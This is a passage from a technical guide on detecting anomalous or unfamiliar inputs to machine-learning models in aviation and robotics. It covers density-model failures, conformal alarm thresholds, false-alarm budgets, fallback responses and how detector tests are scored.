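Here enc is the half of the network that compresses the input, and dec is the half that restores it. The system has to store this second network and run it on every input, but the detector doesn't need access to the monitored model.

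An autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar input with low error. Suppose that two parameters are always equal in training, with values between 0 and 10. An autoencoder that learns to store one number and copy it to both places will reconstruct (5, 5) perfectly and (5, 0) badly. It will also reconstruct (100, 100) perfectly, although this lies far outside the training data. Small objects are also hard to detect from the total error. An obstacle of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.15 per cent of a 512 by 512 image, so it may hardly raise the total. Checking the error separately in each part of the image makes such an obstacle easier to detect.

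A *density model* estimates p(x) directly, and the natural score is s(x) = −log p(x). One common type, the normalising flow, uses a reversible function g to transform an image into a vector with a simple known distribution p_z, usually a normal one. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The last term accounts for how g stretches or compresses the space around x. Training such a model takes a lot of computation, and the system has to run it for each input.

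### Why density models can prefer foreign images

Low density can fail completely as a warning of unfamiliar images, although in principle it should be the ideal warning of unfamiliar data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on one image collection and measured the density of test images from the same collection and from a different one. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density.

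| Training collection | Test images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model assigns a far higher likelihood to a typical image of a house number than to the photographs it was trained on, so a detector that flags low-likelihood images would flag the photographs first.

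The effect persisted throughout training and when the researchers averaged five models. They also found it in two other types of density model. It is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the training distribution. A normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 illustrates this. Its log density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. Ordinary samples have a squared distance of about 3,072. Foreign samples with the same centre but half the standard deviation have a squared distance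 of about 768, so their log density is about 1,152 higher. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their density, as this explanation predicts. The supporting calculation is approximate and applies to a restricted type of flow.

The same example leads to a second explanation. The density is highest at the centre, but hardly any samples fall there, because the region around it is tiny. Nearly all of them lie in a shell about 55 units away, which statisticians call the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore propose in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* to test whether data belongs to this set. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the score for a single input as

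s(x) = |log p(x) − L̄|

where L̄ is the average log density of held-out nominal data. This flags densities that are too high as well as too low, and the 2019 paper reports success in several of the difficult cases. But a foreign image can still have an average density by coincidence, for instance if it is more complex than the training images but also greyer.

A third explanation concerns complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that models give higher densities to images that compress well. Plain colours came first, followed by simple drawings and digits, while random noise came last. One remedy is to subtract the compressed size C(x) in bits:

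s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − C(x)

The score is then high only if the model assigns an image a lower likelihood than expected from its simplicity. *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity cannot explain failures in which familiar and foreign images are about equally complex.

None of this explains why a flow that assigns higher density to images of house numbers never generates any. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the difference between density and probability. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with a density of 1,000 and a volume of one millionth contains only 0.1 per cent of the probability. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways, so they occupy very thin regions. Kamkari and colleagues estimate this number of ways, the local intrinsic dimension, from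 the density model and use it together with the density. They report results that match or exceed those of the best methods based on the same models.

Another view is that a detector should use the ratio of two densities, p_in(x)/p_out(x), rather than p_in alone. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best basis for deciding between two distributions. Using p_in alone amounts to assuming that foreign data is spread evenly over all possible inputs, which is a poor assumption because real foreign images are nothing like random noise. In this view, the compressed size in the score above is a rough stand-in for log p_out.

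Researchers have not settled the matter. *Resultant* calls the fundamental reasons unresolved, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still focuses on a remedy. Its references include a paper on why the effect rarely appears in tabular data. A density model may therefore suit a dozen flight parameters better than camera images, for which engineers should not use the plain density as a score.

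### Data that arrives in sequence

Some sensor faults show only in the order of the readings. The helicopter weight estimator mentioned earlier uses fourteen parameters at 25 successive moments. Engineers can treat these 350 numbers as one input and apply any of the scores above. A frozen sensor then stands out because its readings stop varying, even if each one is plausible.

Another approach is to predict the next reading and score the error, e_t = x_t − x̂_t, divided by its usual standard deviation σ. To find small but lasting shifts, a cumulative sum adds up the errors:

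C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t/σ − 0.5)

If a fault shifts the errors upwards by one standard deviation, a detector that flags single errors above 3σ needs about 44 readings on average to detect it. A cumulative sum with an alarm threshold of 5 needs about 10, and has slightly fewer false alarms. These figures assume that successive errors are independent. Errors in consecutive camera frames usually are not, so engineers have to measure the false alarm rate on real sequences.

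Slow drift is harder to detect if the prediction relies on the sensor's own recent readings, because the prediction drifts too. If an altitude error grows by 1 ft per reading, random noise of 10 ft hides each change. After 500 readings the altitude is wrong by 500 ft, although every reading was close to its prediction. An independent sensor would reveal the error.

Engineers can apply the same idea to a model's outputs. Dario and colleagues list methods for detecting objects that suddenly disappear, change class or have an unusual size. During an approach at 140 knots, an aircraft moves about 5 m between frames at 15 frames per second. At 3 nautical miles from the runway, the runway's width in the image should therefore grow by only about 0.1 per cent per frame, and a jump of 20 per cent indicates an error. This check misses the error if the model consistently follows a taxiway instead of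 the runway, because the taxiway's width in the image grows just as smoothly.

The DLR monitor also checked progress, using a timer that restarted each time the aircraft came close enough to its next waypoint. In the flight test, the monitor showed that the aircraft took too long to reach the fifth of its ten waypoints and never came close enough to the last.

### Detectors that use large pretrained models

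Large pretrained models have learned from far more data than an aviation project can collect. For tables of measurements, engineers can use OutFormer, the 2026 model described earlier. Its published tests gave it a clean dataset as context, so they are more relevant to detection in operation than to cleaning training data. OutFormer did not clearly beat the nearest-neighbour score on *ADBench*, so engineers should compare the two on their own data before choosing the larger model.

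For images, engineers can calculate nearest-neighbour distances from the features of a general pretrained network instead of the monitored model's own features. The detector then depends less on the monitored model's mistakes, and it remains a check on the input in Dario and colleagues' terms. However, a second, often larger network has to run on board, and its features may reflect differences that do not matter for the task.

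Models trained on images with captions can also compare an image with a written description. If φ(x) is the image's feature vector and τ(c) that of a description c, engineers can use

s(x) = max_b cos(φ(x), τ(b)) − max_a cos(φ(x), τ(a))

where a runs over permitted conditions, such as "a runway in clear daylight", and b over excluded ones, such as "a runway in fog". Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This could provide a check for conditions that have no simple formula in pixels. It works only for conditions that someone has thought to describe, and engineers have to test whether the model actually distinguishes them in aerial images.

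For text, a pretrained language model can supply the missing p_out. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) starts from a general model and a copy that developers have trained further on their own kind of text. The score is

s(x) = log p_general(x) − log p_tuned(x)

Suppose the copy was trained on maintenance reports. A report has a log probability of −60 under the general model and −35 under the copy, so its score is −25. A short sentence about cooking has log probabilities of −30 and −33, so its score is 3. The copy alone would rate the cooking sentence as slightly more likely than the report, because short, simple sentences are more probable. Comparing the copy with the general model removes this advantage. The comparison requires running both models and having access to their probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

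Some robots use a pretrained model as their policy, the function that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A detector for these robots has to check actions as well as inputs. It can store the policy's internal features from successful runs and measure how far new features are from them, as with a classifier. This can flag an unfamiliar scene, but it can also flag an unusual route that would have worked.

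Another option is to sample several actions from the policy for the same situation and measure how much they differ. A wide spread alone is not necessarily a sign of trouble, because a task can have several good solutions. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Comparing successive plans is more informative. If the policy plans 16 steps ahead and makes a new plan after 8, the two plans overlap by 8 steps. If the policy keeps switching between left and right, its plans contradict each other in the overlap, although each looks reasonable on its own.

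A robot's plans can be consistent but wrong, as when it firmly grips the wrong object or waits forever in front of a closed door. To detect such failures, engineers need a check on progress, such as the DLR timer, or a second model that compares the scene with the instruction. The second model also makes errors, and if it shares its pretrained network with the policy, both may make the same errors about the scene.

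### Choosing a detector

Domain rules are a sensible starting point because they need few resources and are easy to verify. Which detectors to add depends on the anomalies engineers expect and on their access to the model. In the DLR test, the rules accepted the images taken through tape, while a check on edges could have rejected them. Combining detectors that measure different things is therefore usually more useful than combining several scores from the same logits, although each added detector brings more false alarms.

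No detector in the table can reveal a novelty if no sensor, image or other input reflects the missing parameter. A wrong but plausible measurement still needs to be checked against a second source.

| Detector | Suitable for | What to store or train | Cost per input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain rules | Outliers in measurable parameters | Limits | A few comparisons | Misses conditions that are not on the list |
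| Image properties | Blur, darkness, overexposure | A few numbers per property | A few passes over the pixels | Ignores content |
| Mahalanobis distance | Unfamiliar content, when each class has one compact cloud of features | Class means and a covariance matrix | Small | Wrong assumption about the shape of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Unfamiliar content, when features have no simple shape | Features of all training examples | A search through them | Flags rare but correct inputs |
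| Box abstraction | Unfamiliar features, when memory and time are short | Lowest and highest values per cluster | Very small | Accepts combinations that never occurred |
| Maximum softmax probability | Ambiguity between known classes | A threshold | Almost none | High confidence on foreign inputs |
| Energy | Inputs with little evidence for any class | A threshold | Almost none | Accepts inputs with strong evidence for several classes |
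| Ensemble | Inputs on which models disagree, including estimates of quantities | Several models | One run per model | Models share the gaps in their data |
| Autoencoder | Unfamiliar inputs, when the monitored model is inaccessible | A second network | One run of it | Restores some foreign inputs well |
| Density model | Tables with few parameters; images only with a corrected score | A second model | One run of it | Prefers simple foreign images |
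| Prediction error with cumulative sum | Small, lasting shifts in sensor readings | A prediction model and a running total | Usually small | Follows slow drift |
| General pretrained network | Unfamiliar content, when project data is scarce | The network and reference features | One run of a large model | Reacts to irrelevant differences |
| Comparison of two language models | Text from outside the intended subject | A general model and a tuned copy | One run of each | Fails if the general model poorly represents foreign text |
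| Comparison of successive plans | Robot policies that waver between actions | The previous plan and a threshold | Small for single plans, higher for several samples | Accepts a consistent but wrong plan |

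## Setting the alarm threshold and the response to an alarm

With any detector, engineers have to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm and what the system should do next. These decisions depend on each other because a system can tolerate frequent false alarms if it responds by discarding one camera frame, but not if it responds by abandoning a landing.

### From a quantile to a conformal p-value

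The simplest method uses a calibration set, which is nominal data held back from training. Engineers place the threshold so that only a small share α of the calibration scores lies above it. Scores on the training data would be too low. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training image, and every training image is at distance zero from itself.

This method is unreliable with little data. Suppose engineers set the threshold at the highest of 50 calibration scores. The false alarm rate on those 50 inputs is zero, but the expected rate on new nominal inputs is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, because a new input is as likely as any of the 50 to have the highest score of the 51.

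The conformal p-value corrects for this by counting the new input as a member of the group:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration points. If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α.

This rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below α if the new input and the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If no scores tie, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The rule raises an alarm only when the new score ranks in the top k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only raise p and make alarms rarer.

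The onboard computer needs to store only the kth-highest calibration score, because p is at most α exactly when s(x) exceeds that score. The conformal rule is therefore a quantile threshold with a small correction, which matters most when there are few calibration points. If k is zero, the detector can never raise an alarm, so α = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration points.

The guarantee does not limit the miss rate, because the proof holds whatever the score measures. For example, a detector that gives every input a random score has a false alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent at α = 0.001, but it misses at least 99.9 per cent of anomalies.

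Errors in the calibration data can also increase misses. If five outliers with extreme scores remain among 999 calibration points, every input that scores below all five has a p-value of at least 0.006. At α = 0.005, the detector will not flag these inputs, however unusual they are. Calibration data therefore needs the same cleaning as training data.

### The average guarantee and the guarantee for one calibration set

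The proof treats the calibration data as random, so the limit α applies to an average over all calibration sets that developers might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) point out that this may not satisfy a developer who has only one set. They call nominal data "inliers", following machine-learning usage.

The difference is large when k is small. With 999 calibration points and α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false alarm rate exceeds a value r only if all 999 scores fall below the top fraction r of the nominal distribution, which has probability (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹. For r = 0.003, this is 5 per cent. One developer in twenty will therefore have a detector with more than three times the intended false alarm rate, and will be unable to tell from the calibration data.

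For continuous scores, the false alarm rate obtained from a given calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Bates and colleagues note that the spread of this distribution relative to its mean is roughly 1/√(αn), where αn is the expected number of calibration scores above the threshold. The spread is therefore about 10 per cent of the mean when that number is 100, and about 100 per cent when it is one.

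Developers who want confidence in their own calibration set can choose a higher threshold. The table gives the rank of the calibration score to use as the threshold for α = 0.001.

| Calibration points | Rank for the average guarantee | Rank for 95% confidence in one set | Average false alarm rate at the stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3rd highest | Highest | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 0.050% |
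| 100,000 | 100th highest | 84th highest | 0.084% |

The calculation for 3,000 points is the same as for the model that made no errors in 3,000 tests. The stricter threshold does not limit the miss rate either, and usually raises it.

These ranks are valid only if developers fix α before they see the scores. Bates and colleagues provide corrections that hold for every α at once, so developers can compare thresholds before choosing one. However, with 1,000 calibration points and 90 per cent confidence, one of these corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A detector that uses it therefore needs more calibration points to raise an alarm at α = 0.001.

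### The false alarm budget

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable per frame can produce too many alarms per hour. A camera that takes 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames per hour, so a false-alarm rate of α = 0.001 per frame gives about 36 false alarms an hour. If the system permanently disables the model after one alarm, a false alarm will disable it after 100 seconds on average, assuming independent frames.

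To allow only one false alarm per 100 hours, developers must set α to 1 in 3.6 million. The average guarantee then requires about 3.6 million calibration frames, which is 100 hours of recording. In general, developers need at least as many hours of nominal data as they want between false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate holds for the particular calibration set they use, they need about three times as much data, or 300 hours here.

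Several detectors have to share this budget. If the budget is one false alarm per 100 hours and the system responds to an alarm from any of four detectors, each detector can raise only one false alarm per 400 hours. At one false alarm per 100 hours, a fleet of 50 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day will produce four a day.

Most alarms can be false even when false alarms are rare. Suppose a real anomaly occurs once every 1,000 hours and the detector recognises every one. If it also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Bates and colleagues therefore also study the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are nominal. This is often the more relevant measure when a person has to investigate each alarm.

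A low budget also means more misses. Torens and colleagues describe the cut-off in the air-taxi monitor discussed earlier as a trade-off between the person detector's performance and its availability. Removing more of the unusual images should improve the remaining detections, but the pilot gets no detections for the removed images.

### Correlated frames and drift

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so 3.6 million frames from 20 flights contain much less information than 3.6 million independent images. If all 20 flights took place in dry weather, none of the 3.6 million calibration frames shows a wet runway.

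Engineers can deal with this by treating each flight as one calibration point and using its highest score. With 20 calibration flights, a new flight that is exchangeable with them has a 1 in 21 chance of containing the highest score of all. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the detector will therefore raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of flights, however many frames each flight has. To reduce this to 1 per cent, engineers need 99 calibration flights. If each flight lasts an hour, that is about as much recording as before, but it has to come from separate flights that represent later operation.

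Correlation between frames can also make false alarms arrive in bursts. If each new frame has a 0.001 probability of a false flag, the expected number is still 36 an hour, but sun glare could cause 36 flags in under four seconds, with none for the rest of the hour.

Cima and colleagues describe two patterns in a model's errors across successive frames. An isolated error may disappear when a single pixel changes, so the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But if the aircraft is in conditions with little training data, errors may be larger for a whole sequence of frames. A detector that uses the model's features or outputs is likely to show both patterns, so the duration of an alarm can help distinguish them.

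Drift breaks exchangeability because the calibration data no longer represents operation. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and a dirty lens raises them all by half a standard deviation. At α = 0.001, the false alarm rate becomes 4.8 times as high, or about 170 an hour. At a stricter α of 2.8 in 10 million, it becomes about 12 times as high, so one false alarm per 100 hours becomes one every eight or nine hours. The same drift therefore multiplies the false alarm rate more when the threshold is stricter. If drift lowers the scores instead, false alarms fall and engineers may not notice that misses are increasing.

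Monitoring has to detect both sudden and gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with plant growth, which changes an agricultural robot's images gradually. Engineers can track gradual changes by comparing each week's distribution of scores with that of the calibration set. They should be careful about resetting the threshold automatically from recent data, because readings from a slowly failing sensor would then come to count as normal.

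### Persistence rules

Many systems should not respond to a single flagged frame. A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, a three-frame rule with α = 0.001 would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to one in about 28,000 hours.

The benefit is much smaller with real frames. In the table, the detector still flags 36 nominal frames an hour, but the probability that one flagged frame immediately follows another varies.

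| Probability that the next frame is also flagged | Bursts per hour | False alarms with a three-frame rule | Frames in a row needed for one false alarm per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent frames) | 36 | 1 in about 28,000 hours | 3 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.5 per hour | 12 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 per hour | 57 |

An alarm that requires twelve flagged frames in a row takes at least 1.2 seconds to trigger at 10 frames per second. It can take much longer if the detector misses some frames of a real anomaly, because each miss restarts the count. If the detector flags each anomalous frame independently with a probability of 80 per cent, the alarm takes 6.8 seconds on average, and more than 18 seconds one time in twenty.

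A rule that tolerates gaps is faster. If the alarm requires twelve flagged frames among the last twenty, the delay falls to about 1.5 seconds on average and rarely exceeds 2 seconds. False alarms are only slightly more frequent if separate bursts are rare. Engineers should measure burst length on nominal recordings before choosing such a rule, because the result depends far more on burst length than on α.

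Torens and colleagues leave the final judgement to the pilot. In their design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The counter helps the pilot tell an isolated rejection from a lasting problem, but the pilot has to watch it during a landing.

### Sequential tests

A persistence rule ignores how unusual each frame is. A sequential test adds up the evidence instead, and can respond quickly to a few extreme frames or more slowly to many mildly unusual ones. The cumulative sum described earlier does this for prediction errors. A similar test for conformal p-values keeps a running value W, which starts at 1. For each new frame, it computes

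W_t = max(1, W_{t−1}) × 1/(2√p_t)

and raises an alarm when W reaches a limit c. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies W by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. For a nominal frame, the average factor is at most 1. It follows that the average time between false alarms is at least c frames, provided that the p-values are valid and independent.

With c = 3.6 million, the nominal guarantee is one false alarm per 100 hours. If a fault produces p-values of 0.01, the test needs 10 frames, or 1 second, to detect it. For p-values of 0.1 it needs 33 frames, although a single-frame threshold at α = 0.001 would flag none of them. Without the maximum with 1, W would shrink during long periods of normal operation, and a fault would then take a very long time to raise it again.

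The main difficulty is again that nearby frames are not independent. If one second of glare gives ten frames a p-value of 0.01 each, W is multiplied by almost 10 million, which is enough for a false alarm. Engineers can restrict the test to frames that are far enough apart to be nearly independent, but if that means one frame every two seconds, collecting 10 frames takes about 20 seconds instead of 1.

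Even independent frames share a calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts all their p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's test, a common way of combining p-values from a batch. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate has an average rate of 20.5 per cent. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7 per cent. These figures are limits for large datasets, but the ratio is ordinary, since five minutes of video at 10 frames per second contains 3,000 frames and a calibration set might have 1,000 points. The corrections for a given calibration set solve the problem for independent frames, because the corrected p-values are valid and independent once that set is fixed, but they don't correct for correlation between frames.

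### Choosing a response

An alarm makes the aircraft safer only if the system has a safer option than relying on the model. According to Hodge and colleagues, possible responses include asking a human operator to intervene and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. They also point out that a flagged input is not necessarily unsafe.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
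| Reject the output and use the last valid estimate or another sensor | The gap is short and conditions change slowly | The estimate becomes outdated |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The controller does not need the suspect input | Performance falls, and the switch may cause a sudden movement |
| Hand over to a person | The person has enough time and independent information | The person reacts late or misjudges the situation |
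| Stop, hover or abandon the manoeuvre | The resulting position is safe for long enough | The response creates a new hazard |

The tool for spacing landing aircraft has an unusually good fallback, because a conservative model can always recommend a larger distance, though this reduces runway capacity. The choice is harder for an air taxi that can't tell whether people are on the landing pad. For cases where the system reports a person who is not there, Torens and colleagues suggest using another landing site, getting help from a pilot, or hovering and checking again. The air taxi could respond to an alarm from the monitor in the same ways, but hovering drains the battery, and the other site may be closed.

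The response can also depend on how much engineers trust each detector. Cima and colleagues describe a system that uses a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if navigation sensors show it too far from the line, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as out-of-distribution. The designers did not treat the autoencoder as trusted, so they did not rely on it to enforce safety. An alarm from such a detector can still be a reason to slow down or alert the crew.

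Engineers must also decide when the model may take over again. If it returns after the first acceptable frame, a score close to the threshold can make the system switch back and forth several times a second. A common remedy is to require a longer period without flags, for example five seconds, or to use a lower threshold for the return than for the alarm. Torens and colleagues note that it's an open question whether the model may return at all after a violation of its operating domain. If it may not return and violations are frequent, developers need a more reliable model, a narrower use, or a fallback that performs almost as well as the model.

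### The time available

A response works only if

detection delay + response time < time left before harm

The response time includes the time needed to switch control and the time the aircraft takes to react. On a standard 3° approach at 140 knots, an aircraft descends about 12 ft per second. Suppose the camera lens mists over at 300 ft and the aircraft has to start climbing away by 100 ft, which leaves about 16 seconds. If the pilot needs 8 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and take over, the detector has about 8 seconds to raise the warning.

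Under the earlier assumptions, the rule that requires twelve flagged frames in a row takes 6.8 seconds on average, but it takes longer than the available 8 seconds in about three cases out of ten. The rule that requires twelve flagged frames out of the last twenty almost always leaves enough time. Engineers should therefore compare the available time with a high percentile of the delay, not its average, and use a high percentile for the pilot's reaction time too.

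When the domain is defined by limits on measured parameters, the system can warn before the aircraft leaves it. Torens and colleagues suggest warning boundaries that allow for the time an operator or recovery function needs to respond. In their flight tests, the person detector's domain ended at a height of 50 m. If the aircraft climbs at 2 m/s and the operator needs 5 seconds, the warning has to come at 40 m. These boundaries don't help with sudden changes, such as a bird strike on the camera, because there is no gradual approach to a limit.

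If no combination of threshold and response fits the available time, a better fallback may help more than a better detector. In the example, an automatic climb that starts within one second would leave 15 seconds for detection. However, the pilot would have no chance to reject a false alarm, so the acceptable false alarm rate would have to be lower.

### How false alarms affect operators

People respond less often to alarms that are less reliable. In a laboratory experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. When only a quarter of alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. A detector that raises ten false alarms for every true one could therefore lose most of its value, even if it recognised every anomaly.

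Evidence from actual work is less clear. In a 2009 paper, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts about possible collisions in US air traffic control, of which 45 per cent were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but they found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert came. A plausible reason is that they could check the situation on radar, whereas the supervisor of a neural network may have no simple way to tell whether an alarm is justified.

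Cima and colleagues assessed the hazards of a camera-based system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They rate a loss of the system as Minor if the crew receives a warning about it. Without a warning, they rate it as Major, or as Hazardous, the next level up, when another aircraft poses a threat. This supports a low threshold, since a missed failure is worse than a false report of one. But timing also matters. They rate a fault that lets the system run below 300 ft as Major, because traffic on the ground could then cause false alerts during take-off or landing and add to the crew's workload.

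The system would therefore suppress its alerts below 300 ft. An alarm that the crew can't use in time may do more harm than good, and engineers could apply the same principle to detector alarms in critical phases. However, the suppression can fail, and Cima and colleagues classify suppression that is always active as an undetected loss of the system.

Their ratings assume that pilots stay as alert to other aircraft as they would be without the system. This is a demanding assumption for a system that works well for months, and developers need to test it with real crews. Fewer false alarms may make it less realistic, because pilots who rarely see the system fail have little reason to keep checking it.

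### When the fallback creates the danger

A fallback can put people at risk even when it works as designed. Cima and colleagues point out that braking to a standstill is simple for a car or a taxiing aircraft, but a motorway or a runway may be a dangerous place to stop. A false alarm could stop an aircraft on a runway where another is about to land.

An accident in San Francisco shows how a standard response can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi began its usual response of pulling over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 ft. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Pulling over would have been reasonable after many minor collisions, but here the taxi should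 have stayed where it was. An alarm that indicates only that something is unusual gives a system even less information for choosing between pulling over and staying put.

The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the model. In the design by Torens and colleagues, the pilot always sees the camera image and can judge whether a person is on the landing pad. This helps if the network misses a clearly visible person. If the lens is dirty, a remote pilot has the same poor view as the network and needs another camera or a person at the site.

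Many systems may need their fallback at once. Fog could trigger alarms in every air taxi over a city and send them all to the same few landing sites. Attackers could also try to cause this. Torens and colleagues recognise a similar danger when false detections of people prevent landings in several places at once. Engineers should therefore test whether the fallback still works when the whole fleet uses it.

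Engineers can include the risk of the fallback when they set the threshold. Let q be the share of alarms that are true, h the probability of harm if the system continues through a real anomaly, and f the probability that the fallback causes harm. If the fallback removes the original danger, responding to alarms reduces the overall risk only when

q × h > f

Suppose one alarm in eleven is true and continuing through a real anomaly causes harm once in 100 cases. The fallback must then cause harm less than once in 1,100 uses to be safer than ignoring the alarm. If it causes harm more often, engineers have to reduce false alarms, choose a milder response, or use the alarm only to request a further check.

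## Testing a detector and reading the results

To decide whether responding to an alarm is safer than ignoring it, engineers need to know how many anomalies the detector misses and how many of its alarms are true. Most published test results omit these numbers and report two summary scores instead. These scores measure how well the detector separates two datasets, regardless of how well the monitored model performs on either.

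### AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection

The more common score is AUROC, defined earlier as the chance that an anomaly outscores a nominal input. It equals the area under a curve that plots the detection rate (the share of anomalies flagged) against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC therefore lets engineers compare detectors before choosing a threshold, but a system in operation uses only one.

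For the other score, called FPR@95 or FPR95, testers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 per cent of anomalies, and report the share of nominal inputs that it also flags. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. *AOE* (2026) uses the same name for the reverse. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of nominal inputs, and reports the share of anomalies that it also accepts, which is a miss rate like the figures given earlier for the energy score.

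Two hypothetical detectors show how much the choice of measure matters. Both give nominal inputs normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For anomalies, detector A gives scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and detector B gives scores with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91% | 91% |
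| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 61% | 40% |
| Miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate | 25% | 40% |
| Detection rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate | 48% | 12% |

AUROC does not distinguish between detectors A and B. B has the lower false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, but few systems could tolerate a false alarm on 40 per cent of nominal inputs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, A detects four times as many anomalies as B. Developers should therefore report the detection rate at the false alarm rate they intend to use.

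### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Neither score depends on whether the monitored model was right. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows a prediction, and M the corresponding score for progress with the mission. With f as the model, m as the monitor and f\* as a perfect model, the measures are averages over the operating domain:

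- safety gain = average of S(f, m) − S(f)
- residual hazard = average of S(f\*) − S(f, m)
- availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f, m)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

If every wrong output is equally harmful and rejecting it removes the harm, each measure is a share of the test inputs. Safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost is the share that the model got right but the monitor rejected. Dividing the safety gain by the model's error rate gives the detection rate for errors.

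A detector can score perfectly on AUROC and FPR@95 and still achieve little on these measures. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clear images and 1,000 foggy ones, and the detector flags exactly the foggy ones. Its AUROC is 100 per cent, and its false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection is zero. If the model is wrong on 100 clear and 200 foggy images, the safety gain is 10 per cent, the residual hazard 5 per cent and the availability cost 40 per cent. The error rate among accepted images falls from 15 to 10 per cent, but the system loses 800 correct results.

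### Detecting unfamiliar inputs or detecting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, checked how often this happens with common test data. They used two networks and three collections of familiar images, each paired with nine sets of OOD images, for a total of 54 combinations. The OOD sets contained new classes, degraded images, or images altered to deceive the network. Because the researchers knew where each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it would miss.

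The median detection rate for errors was below 93 per cent for new classes. All the missed errors were wrong answers on familiar images. Detection rates were even lower for degraded and altered images, where the perfect detector also rejected many correct answers.

These rates depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. If half of the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector catches 95 per cent of the errors. If only 1 per cent are unfamiliar, which is more realistic for a well-specified system, it catches 17 per cent.

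The choice of goal also changed the ranking of the six monitors in the comparison. The box method from *Outside the Box* clearly had the highest detection rate for errors, but not for OOD images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they detect. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows this approach and calls a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from.

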